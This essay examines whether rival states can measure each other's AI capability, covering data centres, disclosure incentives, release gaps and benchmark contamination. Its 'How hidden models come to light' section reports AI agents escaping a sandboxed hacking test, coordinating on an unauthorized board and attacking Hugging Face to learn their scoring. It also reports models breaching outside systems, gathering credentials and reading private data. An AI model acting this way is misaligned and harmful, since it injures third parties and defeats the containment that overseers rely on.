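# How far rivals can observe each other's AI development

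## The claim that AI power cannot be counted, and the reply to it

In international security, observability is the degree to which one state can measure another's strength from outside. Governments have tried to do this for centuries, first by sending attachés to count warships in foreign dockyards and later by using satellites to count missile silos, and they wrote treaties based on the totals. The United States and China now both treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and security researchers disagree about whether anyone could measure it in the same way. The opacity thesis is the claim that a state cannot reliably measure a rival's AI capability from outside the way it can count ships or missile launchers. The counter-case is that AI development leaves enough public and physical traces for a rival to estimate capability fairly well.

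The disagreement matters because doubt about the size of a rival's forces worsens the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed in 1978. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbors then feel less safe, because they cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defense or attack, and often cannot tell how many there are. They assume the worst and arm too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* recounts Jervis's conclusion that even states with compatible goals can end up at war this way, and that the danger depends on whether attack has the advantage over defense and whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

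### What there is to count

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers find the weights through a training run, in which computers process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. The model then usually trains further by practicing hard problems through trial and error. The result is a file. Anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original.

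Compute is the calculating capacity used to train and run a model, and nearly all of it comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Training xAI's Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier models (the most capable at a given time) grows about fivefold a year. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, lists compute, data and algorithms as the three main inputs to AI. Compute is the only one of the three with enough physical bulk for an outsider to have much hope of seeing it.

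### The opacity thesis

The argument that AI power cannot be counted rests on four premises: capability lies in software, software is easy to copy and hide, visible hardware is a poor guide to capability, and AI advances faster than observers can track. The international relations scholar Sarah Kreps argues for the first two in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.

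Kreps points out that nuclear forces came with indicators such as missile counts and deployments. AI has no such indicators, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Two developers with identical buildings can produce models of quite different ability. Private companies also do much of the most advanced work, on timetables that may have little to do with their government's intentions, so a foreign observer may mistake a company's haste for national policy.

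Kreps adds that code "can be copied, concealed, or selectively disclosed," which missiles and fissile material mostly cannot. The same set of weights can be in two places at once, and a state may possess models that it never trained. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same collection, thinks this likely, since the leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their work. But he adds that the thieves would then be short of the computing power needed to adapt and run what they stole. If so, copying weakens the link between a state's training runs and the models it has, but hardware still limits how much it can use them.

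The criticism of hardware as a measure of AI power comes mainly from Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Arnold was answering a proposal that the great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. This would require each side to see how far the other has got. Arnold doubts that either side could, because the proxies for progress are poor, progress may come in spurts, development happens in many places, and spying is itself provocative.

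He objects that the proposal relies on a "big three" of proxies (compute, chips and data centers), when new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 surprised American officials. He describes how American analysts could err in either direction. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a rush to build superintelligence when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new architecture because nothing about it is visible from outside.

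Both errors are plausible, but they are not enough to establish the opacity thesis. A proxy can mislead in particular cases and still be right most of the time, and an observer wants to know how far off it usually is. Brundage gives a reason to expect a fairly strong link between proxy and capability: for about a decade, the best way to build capable systems has been to apply more computing power and data to large neural networks. Arnold does not deny the link. He recommends also watching algorithms, talent and energy, which makes sense only if estimation is worth attempting.

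On speed, he argues that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival had a clear picture of it. His extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff," a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Nobody knows whether this can happen. Hardware, however, expands slowly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it covered take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, about what a million American homes use. An observer therefore has warning of a large increase in compute. The objection still applies to a gain in algorithms, because a developer can apply it overnight to chips already in place and outsiders may have no warning.

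Arnold also expects that there will be too many sites to monitor. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and more in allied Europe, many of them with several worksites. He thinks Chinese intelligence has the easier task, because security at Western laboratories is lax, while Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. He allows that the United States has one advantage, because leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models for anyone to download. By his own account, then, AI development is harder to observe in some countries than in others. Splitting one training run across distant sites would also make large runs harder to spot. Epoch AI judged that companies would have little need to do this for the next two years, because single sites were growing fast enough, but it was far from sure that they wouldn't.

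His remaining objection is that observation can itself alarm a rival and worsen the security dilemma. The agents and intrusions that reveal how far a rival has got also reveal how it got there, and the target cannot tell whether a spy is measuring its progress or stealing its methods. This is a strong objection to secret agents and network intrusions. It is a much weaker objection to buying a satellite photograph or reading a published paper, and most of the evidence in the counter-case comes from open sources like these. Kreps proposes using similar evidence as a partial remedy, namely compute tracking, open audits of hardware and the energy use of data centers. Her chapter assumes that governments can follow at least some published evaluations and the scale of training.

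An observer who gets the size right may still not know the purpose. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, describes how civilian and military AI can be confused in a model's inputs, its capabilities, the applications that companies build on it and the way they deploy them. Computers for climate modeling can also run simulations for military planners, and a model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports. He borrows a framework from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that a technology is hardest to monitor when its civilian and military forms look alike and it is used throughout both sectors, because an inspector would then see too many unrelated secrets. AI fits that description closely. This gives rivals more reason to count AI power, though, because the more easily a state can turn a civilian model to military use, the less a rival can learn from the model's present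 purpose and the more it needs to know about capability itself.

### The counter-case

Part of the reply is that data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI calls the common analogy between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, "somewhat inapt" because a project on the scale of today's data centers is much harder to keep secret. Its example is OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. By Epoch AI's estimate, the finished site will need as much electricity as Seattle, more land than 450 soccer fields and $32 billion of construction and equipment, and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, too many to vet individually. The chips also produce so much heat in so little space that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

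Epoch AI uses such photographs, together with building permits and company statements, to estimate how much power a site can draw and, from that, how many chips it can hold. It describes the margins on these estimates as surprisingly narrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends the method, arguing that permits and company publications are not enough by themselves. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so the recommendation is not wholly independent.

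The Manhattan Project shows that size alone does not prevent secrecy. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that its spending peaked at 0.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1 percent for AI data centers by the end of 2025, and it employed more than 100,000 people. It stayed hidden from the American public, Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union had informants inside, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Since then, satellites have been developed, private builders file permits, and companies that need investors have reason to announce their plans. Even if a government ended the permit filings and announcements, rivals could still use satellites.

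The larger gap in this half of the argument is between finding a data center and knowing which model is developed there. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know who uses the compute in a finished data center. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it also concedes that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. When its public database launched in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received worldwide. (One H100-equivalent is the calculating speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.) A small institute compiled that database from open sources in a permissive country, so its coverage does not test how much a government could see of a rival that wanted to hide.

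The other half of the counter-case is that rivals can observe the outputs of AI development. Companies advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. They also sell access to the models or give them away, and their researchers publish papers. These outputs are more direct evidence of capability than the inputs, which are people, chips, buildings and power, but the developer chooses which outputs to show. Inputs are harder to fake, though estimating capability from them takes several more steps, each with its own error.

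### Signals, indices and reasons to mislead

Jervis supplied a way to judge such evidence in a 1970 book. As Jack Snyder summarizes it in *Robert Jervis*, a signal is something an actor can produce at little cost to convey its intentions, while an index is evidence that is too costly to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo explains in her account of the theory that observers should discount cheap signals because a state with bad intentions can send them as easily as one with good intentions, so they don't help an observer tell the two apart.

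James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, an article of 1995, showed why rivals do not simply clear the matter up by telling each other the truth. Suppose two states are bargaining over $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. The disagreement need not be so extreme. With these costs, a peaceful division becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 percent, as when each rates itself at 75. It follows that estimates of a rival's strength can be somewhat wrong without closing off every bargain, and that the room for error grows with the cost of war. (Fearon also shows that states which agree about their relative power can still blunder into war if one misjudges how willing the other is to fight.)

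Both sides would gain from sharing what they know, but each holds back because it also wants a good bargain. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or conceal it because disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a first strike. In Fearon's model, if one state adjusted its demands to the other's announcements, the other would always announce whatever brought the smallest demand, so its announcements would convey nothing. Only costly signals, such as building weapons or mobilizing troops, can change that.

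In AI, a developer that wants investors or a government that wants to look formidable has reason to overstate its power, while a government that fears sabotage has reason to understate it. Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to look further behind than it is. Because the bias could run either way, an observer does not know whether to adjust a claim up or down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence, rates hidden strength as a lesser danger. It sees a greater one in the fact that rivals cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain once one of them has pulled ahead, a problem that better counting would not solve.

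Both outputs and inputs can provide signals or indices. A score that a company reports for its own model is a signal. The model itself, once outsiders can use it, is closer to an index, because the company cannot make it solve problems beyond its ability. On the input side, a press release about a future data center is a signal, and rows of working chillers beside a finished one are an index. But evidence that is hard to fake may still be easy to hide. A developer can keep its best model in-house, and a state can put chips where nobody has thought to look. Observers can therefore use indices to establish a rival's minimum capability far more readily than its maximum, and fear in a security dilemma depends on the maximum.

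### How countable ships and missiles were

The opacity thesis compares AI with weapons that states could supposedly count. In the winter of 1908–09, the British Admiralty came to believe that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnought battleships. Much of its evidence concerned inputs. The arms maker Krupp had expanded its capacity to make gun mountings and bought a great deal of nickel, and German yards had received some contracts ahead of schedule. In March 1909 the minister for the navy told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and the opposition put the number higher. The cabinet, which had been debating whether to build four new ships or six, ordered eight. Germany had fewer than a dozen when the spring of 1912 came. Dreadnoughts took more than two years to build, in plain view on slipways, but the British still got the number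 wrong because they were estimating the rate of production from factory capacity. Motives were also in doubt. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) uses the same naval race to illustrate how hard it is for states to reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves.

The "missile gap" was a worse miscount. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961 a new estimate, drawing on photographs from the first American spy satellites, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The true figure seems to have been about four. Khrushchev's boasts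 were signals of the sort Fearon describes, while the photographs were indices, and the satellites that took them made it possible to count the missiles.

Satellites could count missile launchers but not warheads. The first Soviet-American agreement to limit strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could check. Both sides were by then learning to fit several warheads to one missile, and their warhead totals rose by thousands while their launcher totals stayed the same. Later treaties dealt with this through counting rules. Under the 1979 treaty, if a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The 1991 treaty assigned each type a number of warheads and added inspections on the ground.

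An outsider can count a rival's chips and data centers but has to infer its AI capability from them, roughly as rivals once counted missile launchers and inferred the number of warheads. The convention for estimating warheads this way worked because a rocket can lift only so much, and test flights showed the other side roughly how much. Nobody has found a comparable limit on the capability a developer can get from a given number of chips. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, keeps improving, and an outsider has to estimate the rate of improvement as well.

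## Why companies advertise their models, and what they hold back

Leading AI companies constantly announce what their models can do because they need to convince customers to pay for access. Rivals, including foreign governments, see these announcements too, which can save them from having to infer a model's capabilities from the developer's chips. How much rivals learn this way depends on what a company gains by disclosing information and what it loses when rivals see it.

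### Why silence looks like weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that market pressure alone can make sellers reveal the quality of their goods, even when the goods are poor. Economists call this process unraveling, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research, explains how it works.

Suppose five companies have models worth 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 to a buyer. Each company knows what its own model is worth and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five values but not which company has which, and they pay what they expect a model to be worth. If no company discloses its model's value, buyers pay 50 for each. The companies with the models worth 90 and 70 can get more by disclosing, so they do. Buyers then realize that the remaining three models are worth 30 on average, so the company with the model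 worth 50 gains by disclosing too. Buyers would now pay 20 for either of the last two models, so the company with the model worth 30 also discloses. Buyers can then work out that the last model is worth 10, whether or not its company discloses.

If buyers treat silence as bad news, all but the worst firm will disclose voluntarily, but people make this inference imperfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients were too trusting about what they hadn't seen unless they got repeated feedback.

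Observers of the AI industry often infer from a company's silence that its model is not exceptionally strong. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Wonder and Argon, two models still in their evaluation periods, were almost certainly no match for Opus 5.5, the newest model from the American company Anthropic, "or we would hear about it very loudly." The inference is sound if a company with a very strong model would gain by saying so at once.

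A customer would suspect a silent laboratory of having only a weak model, while a rival state in a security dilemma will tend to suspect it of hiding a strong one. They differ because each worries about the possibility that is worst for itself.

### When disclosure has a price

Unraveling stops short when disclosure costs something, and in technology the usual cost is that competitors learn from what a firm reveals. Robert Verrecchia worked out the consequences in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition in a simplified form:

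T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

Here x is what a model is worth, c is the cost of disclosing, and T is the threshold above which companies disclose. The right-hand side is the average worth of all models worth T or less, which is what buyers will pay a silent company. The equation describes a company whose model is worth exactly T, which does equally well whether it discloses and pays c or stays quiet.

If model values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average below any threshold is half the threshold, so the disclosure threshold T is twice the disclosure cost c. When disclosure costs 15, companies with models worth more than 30 disclose. When it costs 40, only those with models worth more than 80 do. At 50 or more, no company discloses, because buyers pay 50 to a company that doesn't, and even the company with the best model would net no more than that by disclosing.

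In this version the cost is the same for everyone, so the silent companies are always the weaker ones. Smith notes a common criticism, that the cost ought to depend on how good the firm's news is. It surely does in AI, where a better model gives rivals more to copy. If disclosure would cost the best of the five companies 60 and the others nothing, one stable outcome is that the companies worth 70 and 50 disclose while those worth 90, 30 and 10 stay silent. Buyers pay a silent company about 43, the average of those three, and the best company prefers this to the 30 it would have left after disclosing. Smith describes a similar result from 1990 by Alfred Wagenhofer, whose model includes another party that is more likely to act against the firm the better the firm's news is. In some outcomes of that model, firms disclose only moderate values. An observer then cannot tell the strongest companies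 from the weakest, because both are silent.

Whether a company benefits from disclosure also depends on what it reveals. Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors from news that encourages them. A firm that announces progress on its own technology may lead rivals to produce less, so it has a strong reason to announce it. News that applies to the whole industry, such as strong demand for a product they all sell, leads rivals to expand, so the firm tends to keep it quiet. An AI company can thus publish a test score, which impresses customers but gives competitors little information about how to match it, while keeping its training methods secret. The leading American companies do roughly this. Even a score helps rivals somewhat, because they learn that a certain level of performance is reachable. Releasing the model helps them more, because they can use distillation, which means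 training their own models on the released model's outputs.

Silence can also mean that a company has nothing to report, a case Ronald Dye added in 1985. Suppose again that models range evenly from 0 to 100, but that half the companies don't yet know how good their next model is and cannot prove that they don't know. The other half can then hide bad news by staying silent too. By Smith's equations, any company that knows its model is worth less than about 41 does better to say nothing. Outsiders seldom know when a training run has ended, so with every large developer they face the problem of telling whether silence means bad news or no news yet.

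### What companies publish, and what the law makes them publish

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores and a system card. The company chooses the benchmarks and how to run them, so it can easily make the model look good. But customers will soon try the model themselves and would notice if it lacked the abilities the company claimed. The system card is longer and reports the results of the developer's tests for dangerous abilities and unreliable behavior. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," though it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

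Companies rarely volunteer that their products are dangerous. Dranove and Jin give the example of the cigarette industry, where no seller discusses the harm because even a manufacturer with a less harmful cigarette would frighten smokers away from every brand, including its own, by raising the subject. AI companies have less reason to stay silent, because warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. This makes system cards hard for rivals to interpret, since a company trying to impress investors may emphasize a danger that one worried about regulators would play down.

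California and the European Union have made part of this disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets. They must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, but California exempts those summaries from its public records law, so rivals cannot use that law to get them.

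The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to publish some information and give other information only to regulators. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they trained on. They must also keep technical documentation, including the compute and energy used in training, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer whose training run passes 10^25 calculations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Rivals would most like to have the compute and energy figures, but regulators keep them confidential.

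Compulsory disclosure can also discourage companies from finding things out. Dranove and Jin, illustrating work by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, give the example of a drug company that may run fewer studies of side effects if it must publish every one. An AI developer that must publish its tests for dangerous abilities may likewise run fewer of them, unless the law also requires the tests.

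### What a prospectus reveals

Companies disclose their costs when they sell shares, because investors want to know about them even though customers don't. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses gave figures for their spending on computing. The largest disclosure so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing that American companies must make before they first offer shares to the public. Its cover states that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy, but investors can sue over false statements in it. This legal backing is stronger than that for a launch announcement, so a prospectus is closer to an index, meaning evidence that is hard to fake.

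Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that $2.38 billion of this went to serving customers, at most $640 million to free access, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use, roughly five times as much as in the first half of 2025. This breakdown is more informative than the total, and a rival could hardly have learned it from buildings or chips, since the same hardware does all three jobs.

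Compute is harder to estimate than spending. Anthropic uses chips from four suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and according to Tom's Hardware it discloses neither their shares nor its total power in gigawatts. If, for illustration, an hour on one H100-equivalent costs $2, spending $5.93 billion in six months would pay for about 680,000 of them running continuously. At $1 an hour it would pay for nearly 1.4 million, and at $3 about 450,000. Even if the spending figure is accurate to the last million dollars, the compute estimate can be off by a factor of two or three. The filing also omits how Anthropic divides its machines between research and training.

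The filing is even vaguer about the future, and its public version leaves out the total of Anthropic's computing commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two outside estimates, up to $807 billion from MarketWatch and at least $518 billion from Reuters. It cautions that the first includes potential spending and the second comes from an earlier draft. Firms often redact parts of the contracts they have to file, according to research cited by Smith.

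Suppliers sometimes disclose what a customer does not. *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investment platform Augment, was written before the public filing and noted that a filing by Elon Musk's company SpaceX had revealed a reported contract under which Anthropic would pay xAI, another Musk company, $1.25 billion a month for computing. Anthropic later confirmed a large deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, in its prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic will be running in 2030.

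A company and its bankers also choose when to publish a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft confidentially, but did not publish the full text until October 26, although Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) described a copy of the confidential version four weeks earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has also filed confidentially but has put off its listing until next year, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports, so investors and foreign analysts still lack comparable accounts for it. A developer that stays private, as DeepSeek has, need not publish accounts.

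### The release gap

All of these disclosures describe either a model the company has chosen to show or its spending on models in general. A company's best model is usually one it has not yet released. The release gap is the time between when a developer has a model internally and when outsiders can test it. Some of this gap is unavoidable because staff need weeks or months to train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it and make it cheap enough to run.

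Outsiders can measure the gap between a model's development and its release only when something reveals that the model exists. *Under the Radar* (America First Policy Institute, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that OpenAI launched its flagship GPT-5 that August while the experimental model, which was better at mathematics, remained internal and months from release.

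The cases of 2026 are more varied. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected outside partners. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had tested an early version in March and put the figure at 16 hours or more. In June Anthropic began general sales of Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. OpenAI warned on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and began giving the model to selected customers on September 3. It had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters reported on September 28, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved that version because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

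| Model | First dated sign of it | When outsiders could use it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | December 2024, announcement | April 2025 | about 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, METR's test | April 2026, selected partners | a few weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7, 2026, OpenAI's warning | September 3, 2026, selected customers | about 4 weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026, press report | release shelved | open |

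These figures are minimums, because a model exists for some time before anyone outside hears of it. They also leave out every model that stayed secret. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that the top companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. That estimate is plausible given the cases in the table, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

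A gap in months can be converted into a gap in capability if one knows how fast AI is improving. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every d months, a model that is g months ahead has a horizon 2^(g/d) times as long. Both the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months in the spring of 2026. At that pace, a two-month lead multiplies the horizon by 1.4, a three-month lead by 1.7 and a six-month lead by 2.8. An analyst who measures a ten-hour horizon in a released model should expect the developer to have an unreleased one with a horizon of 17 hours if the gap is three months, or 28 hours if it is six.

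The size of the hidden gap depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January 2026 table gave 89 days for the period since 2024, which means that holding a model back for six months hides a factor of about four. Delaney and Acharya, writing in August 2025, used METR's older figure of seven months, which gives a factor of 1.8. The method is also somewhat circular, because the trend comes mostly from released models and their release dates. If companies began to hold models back for longer, the measured trend would slow while the hidden gap grew.

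A rival that knew how long a company holds its models before release could correct for the delay. If it knows only that the delay is between one month and six, the best internal model could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8 times as capable on this measure as the best released one, and a cautious state will plan for the higher figure. Comparisons between two countries' released models are off by the difference in their delays. If an American company holds its models for four months and a Chinese company holds its own for one, comparing released models will understate the American lead by three months.

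The model a company releases may also be weaker than the one it keeps, as with Fable 5. Foreign analysts who tested Fable 5 would not have measured Mythos 5's hacking ability or its skill at AI research. For a short time they could test neither model, because on June 12 the American government barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreigners, and the company withdrew both from everyone. The government lifted the restriction on Fable 5 on June 30.

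### How hidden models come to light

OpenAI has advertised a model that it won't release. On October 6, 2026, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had written. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Anyone can confirm that those proofs are correct without access to the model, so they are stronger evidence than a score that a company reports for itself. OpenAI conceded that results without such a proof could contain errors. The manuscripts don't show how many attempts the model needed or how much the computing cost, and the model may be far less capable at other work.

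Other models become public against the company's wishes. The public learned from the press that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, and the America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos, not covered by the export restrictions, finished training in late June. Such stories usually come from people inside the company. Carelessness also exposes models. Delaney and Acharya recount that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office Musk had set up in the American government, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

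The most revealing disclosures of 2026 followed an attack between July 11 and 13 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. These agents were supposed to be isolated inside a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

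Rivals learned several things from the breach that OpenAI had not planned to tell them. Its agents could break into a real company, hundreds of them could coordinate without instructions, and OpenAI could not reliably contain them. The breach is much harder to fake than a benchmark score, since the victim reported the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. But it shows only the minimum the agents could do. They may have been capable of more, and outsiders learn nothing from attacks that nobody notices.

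Anthropic made similar admissions on July 30, after its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. One of those models was internal, according to Anadolu Agency. The prospectus later gave more detail. According to The Indian Express's summary, four models got into outside systems during exercises lasting 10 to 34 hours, and an early model gained administrator access to one system, collected credentials and read a person's private information. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against technology theft. This disclosure would interest a foreign analyst a good deal, because it dates a training run that outsiders could not otherwise have seen.

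Governments do not see everything their own companies do either. An American executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which agencies can test a powerful model for up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute objects that agencies get access only if the developer plans to release the model, so a company could use a better one internally for months without the government knowing much about it. The institute also says officials have no view of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, because it has never released a model. According to disclosure theory, the company can stay quiet because it has no customers to convince and can show its results to investors in private.

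### Whether the gap will grow

Delaney and Acharya expect the release gap to widen once AI models can do much of the work of AI research. A company that sells such a model gives its competitors the means to catch up. If it keeps the model to itself, it can build the next one faster than they can, and it then has even more reason to withhold that one. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its private code, that only its own engineers could use. Delaney and Acharya think some important systems may never reach the public.

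In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure rises with the quality of a company's AI until the best companies stop disclosing. Two pieces of evidence suggest that this cost is rising. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its code, and thezvi reads its prospectus as making automated AI research the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if that fails. The America First Policy Institute also thinks the gap between the best private models and the public ones is probably widening, but because companies now give selected partners access first as a precaution against misuse. This widens the gap even when no company is trying to keep a research tool to itself.

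The main pressure to release models is financial. Companies need to release better models to attract customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, and they need those customers to help pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. Customers also notice when a company falls behind. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi attributes partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. A company that kept its best model internal for a year would lose sales every quarter unless its rivals did the same, though the research it gained might be worth more than the lost sales.

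The dated cases don't settle the matter. The gap was four months for o3, before models did much research, and an estimated two months for early 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, the later delays were due more to safety than to hoarding. Either way, a foreign observer sees a company with a model that nobody else can test.

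## How benchmark scores mislead

Outsiders often judge a new model by its benchmark scores before they have tried it. A score takes several steps to produce. Someone writes a set of tasks and a way of grading the answers. The developer trains a model on data that may include those tasks. Engineers connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it the tasks, tools and memory, and run the test, often many times. The company then chooses a result to publish. Errors can enter at any of these steps, and researchers have measured how many points several of them can shift a score.

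### Leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability for a year and a half. It consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and must write a fix that passes automated tests it cannot see. The bug reports and original fixes are all on the internet, so a developer that trains on public code has probably trained on the answers, which researchers call contamination.

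OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company searched for leaks in the set, which it had assembled in August 2024. For every problem, its GPT-5 model questioned a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Given only the identification number of one task, Gemini reproduced parts of the repair, including the line numbers.

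OpenAI also gives a rough idea of how much the leaks raised scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. Those 31 problems, out of 500, account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. The model may have guessed some of the 31 correctly, but leaked answers may also have helped it on ordinary problems. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

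A foreign analyst mostly wants to know whether leaked test answers change which model ranks higher. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's scores on original questions and on paraphrases of them. A model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorized the questions does better on the originals. The paper calibrates this method on 74 small models, most of them deliberately given leaked answers, and then applies it to 47 released models. It finds that contamination raised most scores by similar amounts and seldom changed the order.

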